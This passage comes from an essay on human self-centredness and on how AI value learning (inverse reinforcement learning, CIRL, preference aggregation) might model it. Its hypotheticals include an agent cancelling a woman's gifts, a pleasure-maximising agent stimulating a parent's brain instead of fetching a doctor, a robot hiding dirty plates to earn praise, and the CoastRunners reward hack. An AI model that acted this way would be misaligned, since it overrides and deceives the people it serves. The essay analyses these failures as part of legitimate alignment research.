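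Economists often measure concern for strangers with the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. In *Dictator Games* (2011), Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred experiments. People gave away 28 per cent of the money on average. About 36 per cent gave nothing, 17 per cent gave exactly half and 5 per cent gave everything.

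The formula can't explain the people who gave half. If money counts pound for pound, each pound given away costs 1 and is worth a, so a person should keep everything if a is below 1 and give everything if it is above 1. We can improve the formula by assuming that each extra pound matters less than the last. If payoffs count by their logarithms, a person does best by giving away a share of

a / (1 + a).

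Giving half then corresponds to an a of 1, and giving 28 per cent to an a of about 0.4, or a w of about 2.5. That is a modest selfhood bias, but the figure depends on the logarithm, and the average combines the third or so who gave nothing with the smaller number who split the money equally.

It also assumes that people give because they care what the stranger ends up with. If they do, someone who prefers giving a dollar to giving nothing should still prefer it when they could also take a dollar from the stranger. John List tested this in 2007 by offering some people that extra option, and the share who gave anything fell from 71 to 35 per cent. Many people seem to have given only to avoid making the meanest choice available, which was no longer keeping everything once they could take money.

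Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes asked people to divide $10 between themselves and a stranger, then offered them $9 to leave without the stranger ever hearing about the game. Someone who wanted only money should have stayed and kept all $10, and someone who cared about the stranger should have stayed and given away at least the spare dollar. But 11 out of 40 people left with the $9. In a second study, where the stranger would not have heard about the game in any case, only 1 person out of 24 left. So some people give because they want to avoid disappointing somebody, and they would pay to avoid being asked.

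These findings make it risky to infer w directly from a dictator game. They do not show that all giving is like this, since most people in the first study stayed.

### Warm glow

A giver may also enjoy the act of giving, apart from the good it does, a feeling economists call warm glow. Researchers can separate it from concern about results by observing what people do when somebody else gives first.

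Suppose a woman has $46 and a foundation has already given $4 to a child. If she gives $10, she keeps $36 and the child gets $14. Now suppose she has only $40 but the foundation gives $10. If she cares only about what she keeps and what the child gets, she will give $4, so that both amounts stay the same. The foundation's extra $6 replaces $6 of hers. If she gives only for the warm glow of giving, the foundation's money can't replace her own, and she will cut her gift only because she has less to spend.

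In *Why Do People Give?* (2017), Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie tested how far people give to help the recipient and how far they give for the pleasure of giving, known as warm glow. They matched each participant with a child whose family had suffered a house fire, and participants could pay for books for that child. The researchers varied how much a foundation had already promised. When the foundation gave little, an increase in its contribution reduced participants' gifts by almost the same amount. When it gave a lot, an increase reduced their gifts by less. People with both motives would be expected to give this way, because a child who already has plenty of books gains less from another one, while the pleasure of giving remains. Overall, warm glow was weak, and concern for what the child received explained most of the giving.

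The child's need was unusually vivid, so warm glow may matter more when people give to a large charity where their money makes little difference. The results are also compatible with hedonism. Economists count people as altruistic if they prefer outcomes that are better for others, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a preference may itself be a means to one's own pleasure. A woman who would be miserable at the thought of a child without books would also give less if somebody else supplied them. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that people give for the pleasure of giving, but not against the idea that they give to relieve an unpleasant thought. Experiments like Batson's test that second idea more directly.

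A hedonist can also point to a 1993 study in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much their households would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The hedonist can argue that people who cared about the birds should have offered more to save a hundred times as many. The similar amounts would make more sense if people were paying for a good feeling, since picturing an oil-soaked bird feels much the same however many birds are in danger.

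But people make the same kind of mistake about their own pain. Also in 1993, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute, and on another occasion for a minute followed by 30 seconds in slightly less cold water. When asked which to repeat, about two-thirds chose the longer one, although it involved more pain. Nobody would conclude that they didn't care about their own pain. People are bad at taking quantity into account, both for birds and for their own suffering.

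### Paying to spare a stranger pain

In the dictator game, people mostly favour themselves. Molly Crockett and colleagues found the reverse with pain in *Harm to Others Outweighs Harm to Self in Moral Decision Making* (2014). They divided people into pairs who never met, and adjusted electric shocks to be mildly painful for each person. One member of each pair then chose repeatedly between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The chooser always got the money, but the shocks went sometimes to the chooser and sometimes to the stranger.

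On average, choosers gave up about £4 to avoid 20 shocks to themselves and about £8 to spare the stranger 20 shocks, or 20p and 40p per shock. This implies a w of 0.5 for pain. In a later drug study by the same group, people who had taken a placebo paid about 35p per shock to spare themselves and 44p to spare the stranger, which implies a w of 0.8. In both studies, people gave a stranger's pain more weight than their own.

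The participants probably didn't care more about strangers than about themselves. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people can't tell how much a shock will hurt somebody else, so they choose to be cautious. People may also hate to profit from someone else's pain. An egoist would add that the participants were paying to avoid guilt, but the experiment did not test this.

In *Harm to Self Outweighs Benefit to Others in Moral Decision Making* (2017), Lukas Volz and colleagues varied who got the money. When the money went to the chooser and the shocks to a stranger, the result matched Crockett's. But choosers were very reluctant to take shocks themselves to earn money for a stranger.

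No single value of a can explain both results. People who turn down more money to spare a stranger than to spare themselves must have an a above 1, whereas people who won't put up with mild shocks to earn a stranger a good sum must have a low one. Perhaps people care a lot about strangers' pain and little about their wealth. Or perhaps they follow a rule against harming others for gain, but feel no matching duty to suffer for others' benefit. To find out which, researchers could let people pay to reduce shocks the stranger would get anyway. If people care about the stranger's pain as such, they should pay about as much as the participants in Crockett's study gave up.

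The weight also depends on who the other person is. In 2006 Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin asked students to imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, and to say how much money they would give up so that a particular person on the list could have $75. The amounts fell with the person's place on the list, N, roughly as

a = 1 / (1 + kN),

with k at about 0.05. Since w is 1/a, this means that w = 1 + kN. It is just over 1 for the closest person, 2 for the twentieth and 6 for the hundredth. The money was imaginary, so the real weights may be higher. But even these students, who were comparing the same good for different people, did not have one value of w. With other goods the range is wider still, since most of the Tibetan monks and nuns who kept their imaginary medicine would have needed a w above 10 for months of life.

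A w estimated from one kind of choice may therefore predict other kinds poorly, which matters to anyone inferring people's values from their behaviour. The evidence does suggest that most people give themselves extra weight when they divide money or time, that this extra weight is usually far from infinite, and that it can disappear when they could profit by hurting somebody.

### Noticing what is one's own

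Some psychologists have looked for self-centredness at an earlier stage than choice. In 2012 Jie Sui, Xun He and Glyn Humphreys told people that a triangle, for example, stood for themselves, a circle for a friend and a square for a stranger. People then saw a shape and a label together on a screen and said whether the two matched. They were faster and more accurate with their own shape, although it had meant nothing to them a few minutes earlier. Maire (2021), in *« Moi d'abord ! » ou l'égocentrisme ordinaire*, counts more than sixty studies that reproduced this self-prioritisation effect.

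People also remember information better when it relates to themselves. In a 1977 experiment, people remembered more words for character traits if they had asked themselves whether each word described them than if they had considered its meaning, its sound or whether it was in capitals. David Turk and colleagues later found a memory advantage for the self even when people only judged whether a word appeared below their own face or Angelina Jolie's. Maire also describes people's preference for their own possessions, their own theories and even the letters in their own names.

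These effects depend partly on company. Chu, He and Sui (2025), in *Exploring the malleability of self-bias in social contexts*, gave people the shape task with a partner and measured how well they could tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. The usual measure is

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms),

where hits are the share of matching pairs that people correctly call matches, false alarms are the share of mismatched pairs that they wrongly call matches, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Someone with 90 per cent hits and 10 per cent false alarms scores about 2.6, and someone with 80 and 20 per cent scores about 1.7. The advantage of one's own shape on this measure grew when people were competing with their partner, and was larger with a partner from another group than with one from their own. Cooperating did not reduce it, and another person's mere presence made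 no difference. None of these conditions changed the effect on speed.

Psychologists disagree about whether the effect is perceptual. Sui and Humphreys argued that connecting something with oneself improves perception automatically. But the shape task requires people to remember whom each shape stands for, so a better score may come from memory or attention. Later experiments suggest that it often does. Caughey and colleagues (2021) found that the advantage disappeared when people only had to say what a shape was or where it appeared. In a 2022 experiment by Woźniak and Knoblich, it appeared only when people thought the connection with themselves was relevant to the task. Other researchers gave the friend's items the advantage by showing them more often. On present evidence, people favour information about themselves when the task gives them a reason to think about whose it is, but there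 is little sign that they see it better.

Even if the effect were automatic, it would not show that people have selfish values. The shape task measures how quickly people recognise something and includes no choice between their own good and anyone else's. People have practised connecting things with themselves all their lives, which would make those connections easy to remember whatever they cared about. Maire says that people show these biases without being particularly egocentric. The preference for one's own possessions is closer to a value, but people who overprice a mug because they own it may still be willing to give it away.

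Researchers would have to measure quick recognition and selfhood bias in the same people to connect the two. They could then see whether those with the largest advantage for their own shape also keep the most money or let a stranger receive the most shocks. There is no strong reason to expect this link. A mother may wake at once to her own child's cough and sleep through that of a neighbour's child, because the first child is hers, and still sit up until morning for her child's sake.

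## What an agent gets wrong if it assumes people are selfish pleasure-seekers

An artificial agent that acts for people has to know what they want, and nobody can write it a complete list. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) imagine a household robot that cooks the family pet because it knows the pet is nutritious but not what the pet means to the family. Value learning is meant to avoid such mistakes by having the agent infer what people value from their behaviour, words or feedback. The agent must then assume something about how people's values lead to their choices. If it assumes that people are selfish pleasure-seekers, it will misread much of what they do, and watching them for longer may not correct the error.

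### Inferring values from choices

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and a program learns how to behave. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000. They looked for a reward under which the observed behaviour did better than any alternative, which causes trouble when people make mistakes. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues assumed instead that people usually, but not always, choose the better option. Most researchers have since used some version of their rule,

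P(a) ∝ exp(β U(a)).

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, and U(a) is how much the person values it. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the person almost always picks the best one. With two options, a and b, only the difference in value matters:

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(a) − U(b)))).

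Developers of chatbots use the same rule when they ask people which of two answers is better and infer a score for each answer.

This rule doesn't require people to be selfish, because U can include a stranger's welfare as well as one's own. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, think that the approach commits researchers to a narrow view, on which values are individual and all of one kind. They read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values, and found that 87 per cent relied on maximising utility and 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. The lack of definitions is a fair criticism, but the reliance on maximising utility doesn't show that the field assumes egoism or hedonism. Pairs of annotators agreed only 54 per cent of the time on whether a paper treated value as one thing or several. A designer introduces the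 selfish assumption by restricting what U may contain, for example by counting only what happens to the user.

### A woman who gives

Suppose a woman can keep £10 and leave a stranger with nothing, or give up £2 so that they each have £8. Each pound is worth 1 unit of value, and β is 0.5.

| Model of the woman | Value of keeping | Value of giving | Probability that she gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 10 | 8 | 0.27 |
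| Counts the stranger's money at half the weight of her own | 10 | 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 12 | 0.73 |

If the agent starts with even odds between these models, each gift multiplies the odds that she cares about the stranger by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. After three gifts, the odds are about 20 to 1 that she cares.

An agent that starts out doubting that people care about others can still correct itself. If it puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 against her caring, ten gifts will move them to about 22 to 1 in favour. But if it gives the caring model zero probability, it will never change its mind, because multiplying zero by 2.7 for each gift still gives zero.

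An agent that allows only the selfish model has to explain the gifts in some other way, and may decide that the woman is unreliable. Giving is the worse option under that model, so unless β is negative, the probability of giving can't exceed a half, and it reaches a half only when β is 0. Judging by the gifts alone, the agent's best explanation is that she chooses at random. If it then uses the same β for her other choices, it will learn nothing from those either, and will attribute the fact that she always books the cheaper flight to chance.

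Alternatively, the agent may decide that she is mistaken, perhaps because she wrongly expects the stranger to pay her back. Either way, it has a reason to interfere. If it manages her bank account, it may cancel the gift, or keep reminding her of the cost until she gives up. If she does care about the stranger, each gift it prevents leaves her with an outcome worth 10 to her instead of the 12 she chose, but the agent will record an improvement from 8 to 10.

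An agent that assumed everybody is generous would also do harm, because it would give away the money of people who wanted to keep it. Adding a single weight for other people is not enough either, because no single weight fits how people trade money against electric shocks for themselves and for strangers. A learner with only one weight would have to treat some of those choices as noise.

### The same gifts for a different reason

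Suppose instead that the woman doesn't care about the stranger but gets a warm glow worth 4 units from giving. Giving is then worth 8 + 4 = 12, the same as when she cared, and she again gives with probability 0.73. The agent could watch her make this choice a thousand times without learning which motive she has. Economists separate the two motives by changing how much someone else has already given, and the agent could change the offer in a similar way.

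| Choice | Probability that she gives if she cares | Probability that she gives for the glow |
|---|---|---|
| Keep £10, or give so that both have £8 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Keep £10, or give so that she has £8 and the stranger has £16 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Keep £10 and take a pill that produces the same glow, or give so that both have £8 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The pill would give her the glow of giving without the gift, just as the calming pill would soothe a parent at a sickbed without helping the patient. If she wants the glow, keeping the money and taking the pill is worth 14 to her, while giving is worth 12. If she wants the stranger to have the money, taking the pill does nothing to achieve that.

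The choice of questions can matter more than the number of answers. In active preference learning, an agent chooses its questions by how much it expects to learn from the answers. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies this method to underspecified rewards. A reward is underspecified if it could reflect either concern for others or the warm glow of helping them. But an agent will look for a question that separates two motives only if its designers have allowed for both.

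### Values and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty is general. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward, R, and a planner, p. The reward represents what the person wants. The planner turns it into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, habits and mistakes. If the person's behaviour is π, every pair for which

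p(R) = π

explains it equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation, so that it has nothing left to observe. Any reward at all still fits the behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

The woman's gifts therefore have odd explanations as well as sensible ones. Perhaps she wants nothing and gives out of blind habit. Perhaps she wants to do exactly what she does in every situation, and never makes a mistake. Or perhaps she wants only money but tends to choose whatever brings her less of it. A selfish model with β = −0.5 represents this last possibility, and it also predicts that she will give with probability 0.73.

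Scientists normally dismiss such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward, and found that preferring simplicity doesn't help. "She wants to do exactly what she does" is about as short as an explanation can be, because it takes little more space than a description of what she does. A sensible explanation has to be much longer, because it must include many details about the mistakes people make. For instance, people will pay more for something after thinking of a high number, even an irrelevant one, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing a sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite of what we thought and always fails to get it, adds almost nothing to its length.

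Some of these results are more secure than others. It is certain that any reward fits the behaviour. The ranking by simplicity depends on using a reasonable programming language, which has no agreed definition. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and they give arguments but no proof. But their main conclusion depends only on the result that is certain and on the fact that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

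People regularly interpret one another correctly, often from very little evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what humans are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. For example, when a man loses at chess, people assume that he was trying to win, not that he is good at losing. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative and think an agent could not learn them from observation alone.

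Asking people what they want doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and the agent has to assume something about how honestly and accurately people describe themselves. But that assumption is much weaker than hedonism. An agent committed to hedonism would have to conclude that every student who knowingly chose the less happy career had made a mistake, although few of the Cornell students saw their choices that way. An agent that gave even moderate weight to people's own accounts would look for something besides happiness that the students wanted.

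### Learning how people go wrong

Before 2025, researchers mostly tried to solve the problem with better models of human error. Owain Evans and colleagues wrote programs that inferred both a person's preferences and particular failings, such as impatience. But a list of known failings will always leave some out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends a more general assumption, called resource rationality, that people make fairly good use of limited time, memory and attention. An agent that assumed this would expect more mistakes when a problem is hard or someone is in a hurry, and would give more weight to choices people had thought about for longer.

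This makes it very unlikely that the woman wants money and keeps choosing less of it, because comparing £10 with £8 takes no effort. But it doesn't separate concern for the stranger from a desire for the glow, because she would be acting competently on either motive. Armstrong and Mindermann also doubted that anyone could work out the details in practice. They added that some versions explain people's errors by what was useful to our ancestors, and so confuse what people want with what evolution selected for.

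More recent work tries to learn about the planner from extra evidence. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) points out that inference from behaviour can fail badly when the agent's model of the person is even somewhat wrong. It proposes adding tasks for which the researchers already know the reward. For example, if people have been told to steer a robot arm to a red square, the agent can see how they miss. It can then learn to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without anyone specifying a theory of human error.

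An agent may learn a lot about clumsiness and impatience from tasks like this. It is less clear what it could learn about generosity, because researchers can tell a volunteer which square to aim at but can't tell her to care about a stranger for the stranger's own sake. Somebody would have to label the reward for real acts of giving, and if that person believed that all kindness was disguised self-interest, the agent would learn the same assumption.

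*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) deals with mistaken beliefs. Suppose a man praises a robot for a clean kitchen, not knowing that it has hidden the dirty plates in a cupboard. An agent that relied on his praise alone would conclude that he likes hidden plates. If it also modelled what he believed, it could work out that he likes clean ones. An agent might similarly find out whether the woman who gives really expects the stranger to pay her back. According to the paper, many models of a person's beliefs can fit the same feedback, so this approach also needs starting assumptions.

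Even a correct model of a person's values can go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that the usual ways of training chatbots on people's preferences fix those preferences at the time of collection and don't update them while the chatbot is in use. A woman who is careful with money at twenty-five may give away a tenth of it at forty, and an agent still using the old data would have to treat her gifts as errors.

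### Pleasure as a target

How much a wrong model matters depends on what the agent can do with it. An agent that can only recommend films will do little harm by assuming people want only pleasure, since they usually do want films they will enjoy. When an agent has more powerful options, what people want differs much more from what will please them.

Suppose an agent looks after the parent of a sick child and aims to give the parent as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. It can either fetch a doctor for the child, which will bring the parent 4 units of relief tomorrow, or stimulate the parent's brain directly, which will bring 10 units a day for life. The agent will choose the stimulation, as its goal requires.

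The same thing will happen with almost any version of this target. An agent can produce pleasure in someone by changing the world so that things go well for them, or by acting directly on their brain. The first way is slow and difficult, because illnesses can be hard to cure and people get used to good fortune. An agent that counts only the pleasure has no reason to prefer the first way, and has a strong reason to prefer the second as soon as it becomes easy. Programs that search for a high score already take short cuts of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one that was supposed to race a boat in the video game *CoastRunners* but instead crashed round in circles, because this scored more than finishing the course.

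Letting people refuse what an agent offers protects them only if the agent must respect a refusal whatever it thinks of the reasons, or if it accepts that a refusal may express something they value. Otherwise, an agent that assumes people are hedonists can attribute their refusal to enter Nozick's experience machine to dread or status quo bias, just as it attributes a gift to confusion, and try to correct what it sees as a mistake.

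The agent also needs a way to measure pleasure. If it relies on what people ask for, it will do best by making them want things intensely. Such an agent would take Patient B-19's button-pressing as a sign of extraordinary happiness, even if he wanted the stimulation much more than he liked it. If the agent relies on what people say they feel, it has a reason to influence what they say.

A convinced hedonist can accept all this and deny that it is a problem. If people want only pleasure, the parent gets more of what he or she wants from the stimulation than from the doctor, and any horror at the idea is squeamishness. This is consistent, but an agent should act on it only if it is very confident that hedonism is true, and the evidence from choices and from helping does not justify that confidence. If the agent is unsure, it can wait and ask. The delay loses people some pleasure if pleasure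 is all they want, but if they want other things too, stimulating their brains without asking could also remove any wish to have it undone. This doesn't count against painkillers, or against an electrode for someone in chronic pain who has asked for one.

### Where an agent could start

A designer who doesn't think the agent should aim only at people's pleasure still has to give it some idea of what people are like. Sarma and Hay suggest starting with what people share with other mammals. They informally divide human values into mammalian values, human thought, and several thousand years of culture. For the mammalian values, they use seven emotional systems in the brain described by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The agent would begin with a rough model built on these systems and refine it by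 watching people.

An agent with a good starting point needs less evidence. If it began with odds of 8 to 1 that the woman cares, it would pass 20 to 1 after one gift, whereas an agent that began with even odds would need three. Sarma and Hay think this could prevent accidents, because an agent that learns from fewer examples makes fewer mistakes while learning. They also hope that an agent that understood people's underlying values would find ways around their disagreements. If one friend wants Indian food for the spice and the other wants Italian food for the noodles, both can be happy at a Thai restaurant.

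The list already describes a less selfish animal than the hedonist's model does, since it includes care and grief, which tie animals to one another. But it describes these systems partly by how they feel. For example, the pain of separation drives a young animal back to its mother. The list was supposed to help an agent work out whether people look after others to make themselves feel better, but an agent that started with it could still conclude that they do. Care is also mainly for offspring and loved ones, so the list gives little information about concern for strangers. It also includes rage, which people often regret acting on. Sarma and Hay present their idea only as a starting point and acknowledge that the neuroscience is disputed.

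A broader proposal defines human values as whatever preferences natural selection has given people as a social species. The agent would work out the details through evolutionary psychology. These preferences would include a sense of fairness and a dislike of cheats as well as a taste for warm weather. The theory might also help the agent recognise mistaken preferences. A craving for sugar did no harm when sugar was scarce, but it makes people ill now that sugar is easy to get, and most people would welcome help resisting it.

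Stories about why a preference evolved are much easier to invent than to test. Even a true story would not show whether people ultimately want the thing itself or the pleasure of having it. Evolution has probably also given people a tendency to favour their own group and a desire for power over others. An agent would need some further principle for deciding not to serve these, and evolutionary psychology doesn't provide one.

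Others think the agent should consider the body as well as the mind. Bodies keep their temperature and blood sugar within limits and destroy cancerous cells, mostly without their owners' knowledge, and one could describe this as a set of values that nobody can put into words. A robot nurse that lifts patients, for example, needs to know which joints will bear weight, and most patients couldn't tell it. A starving girl with anorexia may sincerely say that she doesn't want to eat, but the state of her body is a good reason not to take her at her word.

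Like a body, a thermostat keeps a temperature within limits, but nobody thinks its owner wrongs it by opening a window. What happens in a body seems to matter because of what it means for the person. Bodily values would also bring back much of the selfish model because, like the variables in the theory of homeostatic reward, they all concern one body. A firefighter's body doesn't benefit from entering a burning building, so an agent that started from bodily values would find it hard to understand why anyone goes in. The agent should know what keeps people alive and healthy, but this knowledge is more about how to avoid harming them than about what they value.

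Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more radical change. They think it is a mistake to use preferences as a stand-in for values, as 82 per cent of the papers that Smart and colleagues read did. Preferences depend on context, change over time and can have gaps. Someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom may neither prefer one nor find them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore have each AI system follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. They also think that someone who marks one answer as better than another to train a chatbot is usually judging whether it is a good answer of its kind, not reporting what would please them.

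This proposal fits the case of the woman who gives money to a stranger better than any of the others. If she asked a good human assistant to send the money, the assistant might check that she had understood the offer, and would then send it. The assistant would not need to know whether she cared about the stranger or enjoyed the glow of giving, let alone whether psychological hedonism was true.

However, somebody has to decide what the standards are, and people disagree about what a good assistant should do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this question and look for standards that everyone concerned could agree to. People may be able to agree on standards for an assistant that books flights, but agreement will be harder when an agent advises people about abortion or war, and those with the most power may get the standards they prefer.

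A good assistant also needs a model of the person it is helping. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that judging whether an action is helpful requires estimating that person's goals. When the woman gives a clear instruction, her assistant can follow it. If she only asks it to do something sensible with her savings, it has to work out how much she cares about her own old age, her sister and people she has never met.

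## Whether an artificial agent should copy human self-centredness

Suppose the assistant works out that the woman cares most about her own old age. It still has to decide what to do with that discovery, because if it copied her preference word for word, it would care most about its own old age rather than hers.

A preference about what happens to "me" is a self-locating preference, which nobody can state fully without saying who holds it. David Lewis explained why such attitudes are special in "Attitudes De Dicto and De Se" (1979). He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is. Something similar is true of wants. If the gods learned that the one on the coldest mountain would have a toothache tomorrow, each would know what was going to happen but would still badly want to know whether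 it would happen to him.

To represent a self-locating preference, a utility function u(x) needs a second argument, u(x, i), where i is whoever holds the preference. If a woman and her neighbour both want the last cup of coffee, "I get the coffee" describes what each of them wants, but they rank the two outcomes in opposite orders. Similarly, *Two agents can have the same source code* (Skalse 2018) argues that two copies of a program that aims to gain resources will work towards different outcomes, although their code is identical. Robert Miles commented that this seems to happen because code can refer to the agent that runs it, as people do with the word "me".

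Self-locating preferences, which refer to the person who holds them, need not be selfish. For example, a parent may wish for "my child" to recover. Which child this means depends on who the parent is, and an artificial agent that copied the wish word for word would have no child to apply it to.

### Learning that someone wants coffee

An agent that watches a woman make coffee every morning can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer that she wants coffee. But it could adopt her desire in at least three ways.

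| What the agent comes to want | What it does with the last cup if her neighbour wants it too |
|---|---|
| To have coffee itself | Takes the cup |
| This woman to have coffee | Gives the cup to her |
| Everyone who wants coffee to have it | Has to choose, and may give the cup to the neighbour |

All three fit what happens when she is alone in the kitchen. Watching her with her neighbour would show how generous she is, but not whose coffee the agent ought to care about, which its designers have to decide.

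Turchin argues that a value centred on a person changes when an agent adopts it. If a robot copies its owner's desire for sex word for word, it wants sex for itself, which nobody intends. If it instead wants its owner to find a partner, its preference is about someone else, whereas the owner's was about himself. Turchin adds that concern for something outside oneself is a burden, which an agent will look for ways to escape. This doesn't follow, because a sick child's needs are a burden to a parent who also wants to sleep, but an agent that wanted only its owner's good would have no competing desire.

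Turchin's better point is that many human appetites are safe only because something else restrains them. He says that a fox that gets into a henhouse kills all the chickens because foxes have not evolved a mechanism to make them stop. The woman stops after three cups of coffee because she feels jittery. An agent that learned her taste for coffee but not her reasons for stopping might keep pouring it.

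Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the coffee example themselves and think the problem of the agent wanting coffee is easy to fix. They give the robot one permanent objective, which is to maximise the human's reward, and let it learn what that reward is. Formally, the human and the robot play a game in which both receive the same payoff,

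R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

Here s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are what the human and the robot do, and θ (theta) stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ at the start.

In one example, a woman wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot starts out thinking every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that θ was below a half and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot takes this to mean that she values them about equally, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The woman and the robot therefore both have a reason to communicate, though the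 robot has no desire of its own for office supplies.

But the robot still acts on her selfhood bias, because θ includes any extra weight she gives herself. If she would take the last cup from her neighbour, the robot will take it for her. If the neighbour has a robot too, the two machines may run the same program and still compete over the cup. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, think there may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its owner's preferences if it can significantly affect only the owner, but they do not think a system able to shape humanity's whole future should depend on one person's wishes. Such a system would have to combine many people's preferences, a problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave for later work.

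### Adding up Alice and Bob

The obvious way to combine preferences is to add up everybody's utility. Suppose Alice cares about her own welfare, A, and half as much about Bob's, B, while Bob cares only about his own. If the agent can measure both people's welfare on one scale, it gets

Alice's utility = A + 0.5B

Bob's utility = B

sum = A + 1.5B.

The agent now counts Bob's welfare one and a half times and Alice's once, because Alice values Bob's welfare half as much as her own, while Bob values only his own. If the agent can raise either person's welfare by 10, helping Alice adds 10 to the sum and helping Bob adds 15, so the agent favours Bob, the selfish person.

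Alice's wish for Bob to do well does not make this fair. Suppose the agent is dividing £100, and each person's welfare is the logarithm of the money they get. The agent will give Bob £60 and Alice £40. Alice cares about Bob only half as much as about herself, so she would choose to keep about £67 and give him £33. Even counting her concern for Bob, she would therefore prefer an equal split, which is what the agent would have chosen if she had cared nothing for him.

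Giving each person the same total influence makes the imbalance worse. Alice's weights add up to 1.5, so the agent might divide them by 1.5 to match Bob's total of 1. Alice's utility then becomes two-thirds A plus one-third B, so a third of her influence goes to Bob because she cares about him. Adding Bob's own utility gives two-thirds A plus four-thirds B, and Bob counts twice as much as Alice.

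The distortion comes from differences in how much people care about one another. If Alice and Bob each gave the other half weight, the sum would be 1.5A + 1.5B, and the agent would treat them equally. An agent can therefore serve self-centred people impartially if they are all equally self-centred. In a larger group, the weight on a person's welfare is 1 plus the sum of the weights that others give it. A child with ten relatives who each give her half weight therefore counts six times as much as an orphan nobody knows. Hatred lowers the weight and can make it negative. If three neighbours each give Dan's welfare a weight of −0.4, his total is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the agent will count his suffering as an improvement.

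If Alice found out how the agent divided things, she would also have a reason to hide her affection for Bob. If other people did the same, an agent that inferred values from behaviour would see a more selfish population than the one it began with.

### Leaving out preferences about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described the double counting in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), long before anyone worried about it in machines. He distinguished personal preferences, which are about a person's own enjoyment of goods, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preferences, each swimmer benefits from his own preference and from theirs. Dworkin thought that counting external preferences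 undermines the utilitarian promise to treat people as equals, whether those preferences come from admiration or racial contempt.

The economist John Harsanyi, who defended adding up utilities, proposed a narrower exclusion in the same year. He wanted to ignore antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. This would protect Dan from his neighbours, but Alice would still lose by caring about Bob. Dworkin's wider exclusion solves both problems. If the agent counts only A from Alice and B from Bob, it divides the £100 equally.

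However, if the agent counted only what people want for themselves, it would treat everyone as an egoist. It would ignore a woman's wish to end factory farming for the sake of the hens, and nothing else in its total would represent them. The same goes for a man who wants his late wife's poems to find readers. Excluding a parent's concern for a child changes the total less, since the child's own welfare is already included, but the parent may also want to be the one who looks after the child, and that preference concerns both of them.

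An agent that counts only people's preferences about their own lives has to separate these from their preferences about other people's lives, which Dworkin thought was often impossible in practice. If Bob's good news delights Alice, her delight is part of her own welfare, so counting her welfare also counts some of her concern for him. The agent would need to know how much Alice wants Bob's good for his sake and how much for the pleasure it gives her, which people find hard to judge about themselves.

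A designer can let people's generosity count without letting it reduce their share by separating two of the agent's jobs. When the agent divides something between people, it can count each person's welfare once, regardless of who else cares about them. When it acts for Alice with her own share, it can help her use it however she likes, including giving it to Bob or to a charity for hens. For things that nobody owns a share of, such as the climate, someone still has to decide whether concern for others should count.

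### Correcting people's self-centredness

Some designers may want the agent to correct people's selfhood bias before serving them. One reason to do this is an evolutionary debunking argument, according to which natural selection explains why people hold a value and would have produced it whether or not it was correct. Dale and Saad give the analogy of a person who learns that a pill made him believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true, but he no longer has a good reason to hold it. They cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argued in 2012 that this kind of argument undermines egoistic values but not impartial benevolence.

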